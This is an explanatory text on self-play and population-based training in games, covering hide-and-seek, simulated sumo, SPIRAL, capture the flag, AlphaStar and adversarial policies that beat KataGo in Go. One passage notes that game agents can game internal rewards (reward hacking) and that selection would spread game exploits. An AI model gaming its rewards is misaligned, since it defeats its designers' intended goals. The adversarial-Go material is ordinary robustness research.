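| Blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter | Build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder | Same final score as without previous training, reached slightly more slowly |
| Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |

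The shelter result is surprising because hiders build shelters in the game, yet hundreds of millions of games had given them no advantage at the task. The researchers also tested copies of the policy from each of the six stages. In lock and return, the scores rose steadily, and the final copy did 20 per cent better than the first. In the two building tests, the first copy did about as well as the later ones, even though the players had not yet learned to use boxes at that stage. The first copy was by far the best at counting, and the policy lost that ability with further training.

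Baker and colleagues suspect that the networks store their skills in a tangled form that is hard to reuse. On this view, the gains came from general features, such as a good internal record of where things are, while the skill of building a shelter stayed tied to the circumstances of the game. Each test had only three to six training runs and the differences were small, so the results support only the modest claim that the game helped with navigation and memory.

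Smaller changes to the game hurt performance less. The hiders' rewards declined only gradually when the researchers put the players, without further training, into games with four to six hiders, with three or four ramps, or with extra boxes.

### Wrestlers in the wind

Bansal and colleagues found clearer evidence of transfer. In their sumo contest, two simulated humanoids, each with 17 motorised joints, try to knock each other over or out of a ring. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. If they draw, both get −1,000.

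The researchers then took one trained wrestler, removed its opponent and exposed it to wind, which it had never encountered in training and had no sensor for. They set the inputs that normally described the opponent to zero. The wrestler had 50 steps to steady itself. After that, a gust struck every 50 steps and weakened by a tenth at each step. The wind blew towards the centre of the ring in half the trials and outwards in the other half. For comparison, the researchers tested a humanoid trained to walk without an opponent, with wind from in front or behind.

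| Strength of gust (simulator's units) | Wrestler: average steps before falling | Walker: average steps before falling |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 372 | 179 |
| 300 | 327 | 139 |
| 400 | 247 | 116 |
| 500 | 181 | 103 |
| 600 | 123 | 95 |

Each figure is an average over 200 trials of at most 500 steps. The wrestler's trials also ended if the wind pushed it out of the ring. The wrestler lasted about twice as long in all but the strongest winds, but it did not stay up indefinitely, and its results varied a good deal from trial to trial.

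Comparing the wrestler with the walker favours the wrestler, because a body in mid-stride is easier to topple than one in a fighting stance, and the wrestler had also earned rewards for standing early in training. Testing an agent trained to stand still under random pushes from the simulator would have shown whether the opponent contributed anything beyond practice at being pushed. Even so, the wrestler's balance did transfer zero-shot to wind, which it had never encountered. Wind and an opponent both push the body, so the same reactions help against either.

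The wrestlers' fighting skills were less general than their ability to cope with strong wind. After very long training, policies became good against the opponents they knew but did worse against opponents from separate training runs. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained three policies together and had each face all of them, including older versions. The best humanoid policy from this pool did clearly better than the best one trained alone, while for a four-legged body the two did about equally well.

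Competition may also help policies transfer from simulation to real robots. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) report that drone policies trained by racing each other transferred to real flight more reliably than policies trained alone.

### From text games to mathematics

Sumo and standing in the wind both require balance. It is less obvious why a game should help with a task that shares neither its rules nor its subject. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play on three simple text games and then tested them on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The games were:

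- *Tic-tac-toe*, also known as noughts and crosses.
- *Kuhn poker*, a miniature poker with three cards. Each player gets one card and can bet, call or fold.
- *Simple Negotiation*, in which two players trade five resources that each of them values differently.

One model plays both sides. At each turn it writes out some reasoning and then a move, and at the end of the game the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. Some positions in a game are better than others, however. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the player who moves first has an advantage. The researchers therefore keep a running average of the results for each role in each game, and train on the difference:

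training signal = result of this game − average result for this role in this game

If the first player averages +0.3, a win as first player counts for 0.7, and a win as second player, whose average is −0.3, counts for 1.3. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score in mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

Liu and colleagues trained five models with four to eight billion weights each. Three were *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B had been trained to reason. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. The imitation column gives the scores of models trained to copy 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

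| Model | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The largest gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues retrained the smallest Qwen model with three random seeds, and its average score after self-play was again 44.5 per cent, plus or minus half a point. Doubling the number of games used for imitation training did not raise the score above 39.7 per cent.

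They also replaced self-play with a fixed opponent, using Kuhn poker as the only game. With self-play, the smallest Qwen model scored 43.4 per cent on reasoning. It scored 33.4 per cent after training against a fixed Gemini model and 29.6 per cent after training against a fixed Mistral model, both below its starting score. Its reasoning did not improve with Gemini as the opponent even though its win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent. Because the game was the same in all three cases, this comparison is the study's best evidence that the changing opponent matters.

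It is harder to establish what the models carried over from the games. Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to find common patterns of reasoning in 290 poker games and about 47,000 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, working through a problem case by case appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the answers. Calculating expected values appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the answers. The similar percentages for case-by-case reasoning do not show that it came from the games, because it is also an ordinary way to do mathematics.

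Another possible explanation for much of the gain is that training brought out abilities the base models already had but rarely used, by getting them to reason at length and finish with a clear answer. Imitation alone produced more than half of the improvement in both Qwen models, and the two models with more previous training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points from self-play. These results fit that explanation, though they don't rule out that the games also taught something new. The poor results with fixed opponents show that the kind of training still matters.

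The game results call for similar caution. Liu and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen model against Gemini 2.0 Flash on its three training games and three unfamiliar ones. The Qwen model's average win rate rose from 18.7 to 59.5 per cent after self-play, but an instruction-trained model without this self-play won 57.6 per cent.

Training the smallest Qwen model directly on a standard set of mathematics problems with known answers brought its average score to 46.0 per cent, slightly above the 44.5 per cent it reached by playing the games. Playing the games first and then training on the problems gave 46.5 per cent. Training on the problems first and then playing the games gave about 48 per cent, so the games added about two points for a model that had already been trained on the problems.

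## Capture the flag and StarCraft: populations that copy their best players

Most of the agents described so far learned only from their own games. In population-based training, behaviour passes between agents because weak ones copy stronger ones while all of them are still learning. This works well as long as "stronger" has a clear meaning, but in many games it doesn't have one.

### Copying during training

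Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, to solve a practical problem. Every training run depends on settings that people choose in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update shifts the weights. Poor settings can ruin a run, and a setting that suits the beginning may not suit the end. Finding good ones by repeating whole runs is slow. Population-based training adjusts them while the agents learn:

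1. Train in parallel. A population of 10 to 80 agents starts with different weights and settings, and each learns by reinforcement learning.
2. Compare. After an agent has trained for a few million steps, the algorithm ranks it against the others by its average reward over its last ten episodes.
3. Copy. If the agent is in the bottom 20 per cent, the algorithm picks a random member of the top 20 per cent and overwrites the weaker agent's weights and settings with that member's.
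4. Vary. It multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random. The weights stay as they are.
5. Continue. The agent trains from there until the next comparison.

A small example shows why copying helps. Two learners try to make 1.2 − (a² + b²) as large as possible, both starting with a and b at 0.9. The maximum is 1.2, when a and b are both zero. The first learner's settings let it improve only a, and the second's only b. Working separately, each gets stuck at about 0.4, because the number it can't change stays at 0.9 and its square subtracts 0.81. In the experiment, the weaker learner copied the stronger one's numbers every four steps and slightly changed its own direction of improvement. The pair then reached 1.2, and most of the gain came from the copying.

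Jaderberg and colleagues compared agents trained with the method to the same number trained without it, each with randomly chosen settings. The scores below are for the best agents, as a percentage of human performance.

| Tasks | Random settings (%) | Population-based training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks | 93 | 106 |
| 4 Atari games | 147 | 181 |
| 6 small StarCraft II exercises | 36 | 39 |

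On the three-dimensional tasks, copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both. Starting a new run with the population's final settings also did worse, so part of the benefit came from changing the settings during training.

The method is greedy, because it favours whatever scores best at the moment of comparison. Populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and more erratic results, while 20 to 40 agents were enough for steady gains. A larger population does not solve every problem caused by this greediness. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the training and lower it late. An agent that follows such a schedule may trail in the early comparisons, and the algorithm may overwrite it before the benefit appears.

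### Capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to a team game in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; published in *Science* in 2019). The game is a version of *Quake III Arena* in which two teams each guard a flag. A player scores by taking the other team's flag and carrying it home while their own team's flag is in place. Players can send opponents back to their base by tagging them. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents received only the low-resolution screen image and the points they scored. They played two against two, on a newly generated map each game.

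The population held 30 agents. For each game, the system drew teammates and opponents with roughly similar *Elo ratings*. These ratings, which come from chess, score each player's skill as a single number, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A player with a 200-point lead, for example, is expected to win about 76 per cent of the time.

A win or a loss after five minutes gives very little guidance on which of thousands of actions were good. Agents trained by self-play on the final result alone learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own table of internal rewards, with one number for each of 13 game events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's weights to collect these rewards, and population-based training adjusted the rewards themselves according to who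 won.

At intervals, the system compared each agent with another from the population. If one was clearly stronger according to the ratings, with a threshold of 70 per cent, the weaker agent received its policy, internal rewards and training settings. Each inherited number then had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent. The new agent played 1,000 games before the system could change it again. One agent initially had a large reward for picking up the flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

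This arrangement offers some protection against reward hacking. An agent that collects tagging rewards and neglects the flag will lose games, and the system will replace its rewards with those of an agent that wins. The arrangement does not protect against loopholes in the game itself, because selection would spread any exploit that won games.

Training lasted 450,000 games, or more than four years of playing time. The researchers then held a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games, mixing people and agents at random on maps that none of them had seen. A pair of people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even these mixed teams had a 5 per cent chance of winning. The agents could therefore play with new teammates without further training, which many agents trained by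 self-play cannot do.

Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better accuracy. They reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, against 559 for people, and 80 per cent of their tags hit, against 48 per cent for people. People had a sharper picture and finer controls, though. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level without retraining them, the agents won less often than before but still more often than people did.

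In a second experiment, two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, played repeatedly against the same pair of agents on one complicated map that had not appeared in training. After six hours, the testers were winning consistently. They had drawn maps of the routes the agents usually took and coordinated their flag captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed with every game, as in training, the testers won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6 per cent.

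The agents kept using the same routes however often they lost, because their weights no longer changed. In the tournament, each person played seven games with changing partners, so they had little chance to find such a habit. The result on changing maps shows that varied maps can hide a weakness from an opponent who needs time to study it, but not that the weakness has gone.

### Why the current winner may be the wrong one to copy

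Copying the winner assumes that some agent is the best, whoever it plays against. Balduzzi and colleagues make the assumption precise. In a game that follows ratings, which they call *transitive*, every agent has a strength f, and

result of agent v against agent w = f(v) − f(w)

The choice of training opponent then makes no difference, because the agent with the highest f does best against all of them. In a purely *cyclic* game, each agent's average result over all possible opponents is exactly zero, so an agent can look good only if the opponents it faces happen to suit it.

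One of their test games, *Colonel Blotto*, makes this easy to see. Each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Three sensible divisions beat one another in a circle:

| Division of coins | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5–0 | 4–3–3 | 6–2–2 |
| 6–2–2 | 5–5–0 | 4–3–3 |
| 4–3–3 | 6–2–2 | 5–5–0 |

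Suppose a population of ten agents contains six that play 5–5–0, three that play 6–2–2 and one that plays 4–3–3, and that every agent meets every other. Each 6–2–2 agent finishes with six wins and one loss, the best record in the population. The 4–3–3 agent has the worst, with three wins and six losses. If the algorithm then overwrites the bottom two agents with copies of the top ones, the population loses its 4–3–3 agent, the only one that could beat 6–2–2. After three more rounds of copying, all ten agents play 6–2–2, and an outsider with 4–3–3 beats every one of them.

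In practice the agents also keep learning between copies, so one of them may find 4–3–3 again, but the comparison does nothing to preserve it while it is rare. Ratings do not help either, because if the three divisions meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings. Equal ratings suggest even games, but in each pairing the same division always wins.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the same problem limits what anyone can conclude from a finite set of agents. If the set contains only rock and paper, rock looks like a weaker version of paper, and its use becomes clear only when scissors is added.

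They therefore propose to improve a whole population instead of searching for one best agent. To compare two populations, each side picks the mixture of its agents that does best against the other side, and the score is the average result between the two mixtures. Their method, *rectified Nash response*, first finds the equilibrium mixture of the current population. It then trains each agent in that mixture only against those it already beats or ties with, which makes specialists more extreme. Training agents against the opponents that beat them can reduce variety, as when a rock player learns to beat paper and becomes more like scissors.

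With the same amount of training, the rectified method outperformed three alternatives in Colonel Blotto and in a related game with continuous choices. Ordinary self-play came last, partly because of the usual practice of keeping only the final agent. When the researchers kept every agent self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the population methods in Colonel Blotto but still came last in the other game. Both games are unusually cyclic, so they favour methods that maintain variety. A follow-up, *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), notes that an algorithm that fails to find varied policies gets trapped in small local cycles, which an opponent can easily exploit.

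### How cyclic are the games people play?

Chess and Go players improve with practice and beat weaker players reliably, so these games can't be as circular as Colonel Blotto. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that such games are shaped like a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for how many strategies of about equal skill beat one another in circles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where a few strategies lose to everything, widest in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

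They prove that the middle can be enormously wide. The proof uses strategies that no one would ever play:

1. Number the strategies, and draw up a table that says which number beats which. Any table will do, including one that forms a single long circle.
2. Each player spends the opening moves announcing its number in code, by the choice of moves.
3. Once both numbers are known, the players look up the result in the table and play so as to bring it about, with one of them losing on purpose.

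The number of strategies that can form a circle depends on how much information the players can exchange before the game is decided. Noughts and crosses allows enough for 47 strategies. In Go, each player can place stones in a chosen order on its own half of the board and resign later if the table requires it, which allows a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The theorem shows that such circles exist, but it doesn't show that strong players run into them, because strategies that deliberately lose games are weak.

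To study more normal play, Czarnecki and colleagues built roughly 1,000 computer players for each of several games, using search programs of different depths and including some that tried to lose. They calculated the equilibrium mixture of all the players, removed the players in it as the first group, and repeated this with the rest. Large groups indicate many circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In the games people play for pleasure, the groups were largest at middling skill and shrank towards the top, but in Colonel Blotto they kept growing with skill.

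Games between people show the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted circles among players on the website Lichess and found most of them at middle ratings, where most of the players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

Because of this shape, a population has to be large enough to cover the styles of play at its current level, so that a newcomer can't succeed merely by countering one of them. Czarnecki and colleagues tested populations of different sizes, starting with the weakest players and repeatedly replacing the oldest member. To make the test hard, they always chose the weakest replacement that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck cycling through strategies, but above a certain size, which differed between games, nearly all populations reached the strongest ones.

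It also follows that agents which start higher up need less variety, because the top is narrower there. Training agents to imitate human players first is one way to give them a higher start. However, the argument depends on the sample of players behind it, so it cannot rule out odd strategies that neither search programs nor people use. Superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents using such strategies.

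### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II combines several of these difficulties. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. An early attack can beat a player who invests in growth, a solid defence can beat an early attack, and growth can beat a player who builds too much defence. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned to handle such cycles in a league.

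Every agent in the league starts as a copy of a network that has learned to imitate human players. Reinforcement learning then takes over. From time to time, the system freezes a copy of an agent and adds it to the league as a permanent opponent. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) summarises who trains against whom:

| Type of agent | Opponents in training | Role |
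|---|---|---|
| Main agent | All frozen players, and current main agents | Becomes the finished player |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents only | Finds weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | All frozen players | Finds weaknesses shared across the league |

The league has one main agent for each of the game's three races, the Protoss, the Terrans and the Zerg, which have different units and require different strategies. When an exploiter adds a frozen copy of itself to the league, the system can reset the exploiter to the original imitation of human play. The exploiter may then find a different weakness, while the main agents continue to practise against the frozen copy.

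Unlike the capture-the-flag population, the league makes use of agents that lose most of their games. An exploiter may beat the main agent with a single surprise attack but lose to almost everyone else. The copying rule used for capture the flag would overwrite it because of its low rating. In the league, its narrow success is useful because the final player learns to withstand the attack, without ever copying it.

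DeepMind (2019) entered AlphaStar on StarCraft's official server, with the same maps and conditions as human players. It reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. This tested transfer to new opponents, since none of these people had taken part in training. But a rank averages results over many opponents, so it is weak evidence of how AlphaStar does against the ones who give it the most trouble. The games testers in capture the flag needed six hours against the same agents to find their weakness, and ladder players, whose opponents keep changing, rarely get that chance.

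The rank also reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaStar's strength came from the exploiters, the human games or the amount of training. That amount was hard to match. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to set up a similar league, with one main agent and four exploiters. Its agents generated experience at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30.

An exploiter trained by reinforcement learning may settle on the first trick that works, so finding weaknesses this way depends on luck. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent later gave the exploiters specific goals. They report that this made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league as a whole, which implies that the original exploiters had missed some.

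### Choosing the next opponent

A league soon contains many frozen players, and most of them are too weak to teach the main agent anything. If it met them all equally often, it would spend most of its time on games it was sure to win. AlphaStar's main agents therefore use *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which favours opponents they have trouble with. Each opponent gets a weight:

weight = (1 − win rate against this opponent)ᵖ

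Its share of the matches is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The power p determines how strongly the rule concentrates on hard opponents. For an agent that wins 90, 50 and 20 per cent of its games against three opponents, the shares are:

| Win rate against the opponent | Equal shares (%) | Power 1 (%) | Power 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 36 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 57 | 71 |

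With power 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, for a total of 0.90. The hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.90, or 71 per cent, of the matches. If the agent improves until it wins 80 per cent of its games against that opponent, the opponent's share falls to 13 per cent and the second opponent's rises to 83 per cent. If the agent later forgets how to beat the first opponent, that opponent's share rises again. The rule therefore helps prevent the agent from cycling through the same strategies, as long as the opponents it has forgotten how to beat are still in the pool.

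The rule can also waste matches on opponents that the agent is far too weak to learn from, because an opponent it never beats gets the greatest possible weight. Leagues therefore mix in other matches. In DI-engine's *starcraft player*, an open-source version of the league code, half of a main player's matches follow the prioritised rule with power 2, and another 35 per cent are self-play.

Much smaller projects have since used prioritised matching. In 2026, Gavin and Bronz used it with power 2 for their simulated drones, with a score that also depends on how quickly a pursuer makes the catch. They found that it produced policies that coped better with different opponents.

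### Populations of programs

A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights that no one can read. *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the population but replaces the networks with short Python programs that a language model writes. In one test game, a sumo match, two simulated robots try to push each other out of a ring without running out of energy.

The system keeps its best programs in a global pool, which at the start contains one program that moves at random. Each round then works as follows:

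1. Write. The language model receives a description of the game, the three programs with the highest Elo ratings and explanations of how they work. It writes a new program.
2. Repair. The system runs the program and returns any error message to the model until the code works.
3. Play. The new program plays opponents from the global pool, and the system draws higher-rated opponents more often.
4. Review. A language model reads the program and a condensed record of the games, identifies why it lost and suggests changes. The first model rewrites the program accordingly.
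5. Admit. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the program wins more than 60 per cent of its games on average. It then joins the global pool.

The language model reads three successful programs and can combine their ideas, whereas population-based training in capture the flag copies one agent's weights exactly. A person can also read the finished program and see, for instance, that it always charges when the opponent is near the edge. The process still depends on human guidance. The instructions for the sumo game explain the physics and the energy rules and tell the model to force the opponent out while staying in.

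Lv and colleagues report that the ratings rose over the rounds and that the final programs won more often on average than those from other ways of prompting a language model. These comparisons support using a population, but they do not show that the programs would beat neural networks trained by self-play.

The admission rule can accept a program that always loses to some opponents, which is the weakness Colonel Blotto exposes. A program that always beats five of seven opponents and always loses to the other two wins about 71 per cent of its games, which is enough to pass. The choice of opponents does not correct this, because it is based on their general rating and not on whether they beat this particular program. AlphaStar's rule would make the program play those two opponents again immediately.

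## Go: superhuman programs beaten by weak opponents

A program can win nearly all its games and still lose almost every time to one particular opponent. This has happened in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat one of these programs in 97 per cent of games, even though the opponent itself lost to amateurs.

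### How AlphaZero-style programs learn

Most strong Go programs learn in the same way as AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018. AlphaZero used no human games and improved only through self-play. The program that Wang and colleagues attacked, KataGo, repeats four steps:

1. Assess. The program feeds the board into a neural network, which outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.
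2. Search. The program explores continuations with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each *visit* follows one line of play until it reaches a new position, and the network assesses that position.
3. Play. The program favours the moves that the search visited most.
4. Learn. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the results of the search, and its estimate of winning towards the actual result of the game.

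The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network has something better to imitate. At each of its own turns in a line of play, the program follows the move with the highest value of

average estimate after the move + α × probability of the move × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

where α is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has an average estimate of 0.60, a probability of 0.5 and 81 visits, so it scores about 0.66. Move B looks worse at 0.50, but it has a probability of 0.4 and only 19 visits, so it scores 0.70 and gets the next visit. A move with a probability of 0.001 would get a bonus of at most 0.01, so the search could ignore it for a long time.

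The search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but it uses the same network to assess the positions it reaches. If the network makes the same mistake in all of those positions, the mistake can remain even after a long search.

### What a rating establishes

David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any person when it searches with more than 128 visits per move. With 512 visits, they put its Elo rating at about 4,500, over 600 points above the top human player. A 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97 per cent of games.

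Wang and colleagues estimated that figure indirectly, without games against the top player. They started from ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and linked it to KataGo through games between programs. The calculation assumes that results between these players are transitive.

KataGo's rating is good evidence that it beats opponents who try to play well in the usual sense. It is weak evidence about opponents who play badly in a way that nobody has tried, because the games behind the rating include hardly any of them.

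### Training an opponent against a frozen program

An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to make a particular opponent fail. Wang and colleagues trained theirs in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. AlphaStar's exploiters were trained for a similar purpose, but here KataGo was not updated after its losses.

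The adversary also used a modified search, which took KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network. The researchers had to be able to run the network on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights.

The adversary started with random weights, so it would have lost every game to a strong KataGo and learned little. The researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed 50 per cent. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in steps up to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

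The researchers had earlier found an attack that needed much less computation. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The adversary took one corner and left a few stones elsewhere on the board. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent and passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under the scoring rules KataGo scored no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. Two people would normally have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them.

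Although this looks like a technicality, KataGo had trained under these rules. The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, and the patched KataGo sometimes had to move first because it could no longer pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

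Training against the patched program produced the main attack, which doesn't depend on passing and also works on KataGo without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move in every game reported below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

The last two figures are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way, but more search clearly helps. However, 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on a fast home computer, so this is not a practical defence. If the players take each colour equally often, a win rate of 97.3 per cent means KataGo's exploitability with 4,096 visits is at least 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

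### The group that KataGo misjudges

The adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small square group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and the game with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole ring.

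In a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing information along a group from stone to stone. In a loop, the information comes back to where it started. The network does not detect the repetition, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe.

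Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the network. They changed a single stone, which broke the loop but left the best moves and the safety of every group the same. A few parts of the 26th layer responded very differently to the two boards. The network is therefore sensitive to the loop itself, though this doesn't prove that it counts liberties twice.

Self-play gave KataGo little chance to correct the mistake. Loops are rare in normal games, and in self-play both players were copies of the same network. If the network evaluated a loop as safe, neither copy was likely to attack it, so the training games contained few captures to learn from.

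More search helps in some of these positions. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits.

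The adversary is weak in ordinary play. The researchers put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, also beat it. So novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who would beat novices. This circle contains one of the strongest programs in the world, but looking only at strong players would not have revealed it. Czarnecki and colleagues expected such circles to become rarer as play improves, which may still be true among players who all try to play well.

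### Attacks by people and on other programs

Being able to run the opponent's network helped the researchers find the weakness, but a player can exploit it without that access. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack himself, without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone else and the strongest program on the KGS Go server at the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, an independently trained program, even when they used 100,000 search visits per move.

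Loops are rare in normal games, so the weakness seldom affects people who use KataGo for practice. But an opponent who wants a loop can usually make one. The researchers examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in all of them it had still formed a complete loop or one missing a single stone. KataGo is popular, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years since the program's release.

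The researchers also ran the adversary, without further training, against two programs it had not played before. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, while its opponents played differently.

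People did better because they could adapt. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the commercial program FineArt. Several programs therefore share the weakness, but the exact way to exploit it differs between them, and even between versions of KataGo. Retraining the adversary against a later KataGo network reduced its win rate against the original one from 97 to 56 per cent.

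Programs that learn in similar ways can thus share a weakness even though different people trained them separately, so checking one against another may not reveal it. If five such programs all rate a ring of stones as safe, the other four ratings add little evidence to the first.

### Training on the positions that KataGo misjudges

Wu responded by changing KataGo's training so that, from December 2022, about one self-play game in 1,250 started from a position with a loop. He had selected or altered many of these positions by hand. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 400 games against the newest network when KataGo could search. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the same network with 4,096 visits per move.

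Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued this contest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and tested two other defences. They used Wang and colleagues' method to train new adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table compares the computing used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computing used to train the program.

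| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (%) | Adversary's training cost (% of program's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, against a loop attack | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| The same | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
| KataGo, December 2023, against the "gift" attack | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| KataGo, May 2024, against a loop attack | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| The same | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
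| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

The new loop attacks vary the size of the ring or the stones inside it. An amateur can stop every one of them the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. KataGo had trained on thousands of games that started from loops, but what it learned did not transfer reliably to loops of a slightly different shape.

In the "gift" attack, which uses no loop, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then tries to capture one stone in return. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevents this, and an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trains with the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

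People can also beat the defended networks, but with more difficulty. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network playing without search. According to the site, when the network searches more, the attacker must play more precisely, which makes the method hard for people to learn.

### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

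If training against one attack leaves a program vulnerable to another, the training could be repeated until no attacks are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved defender.

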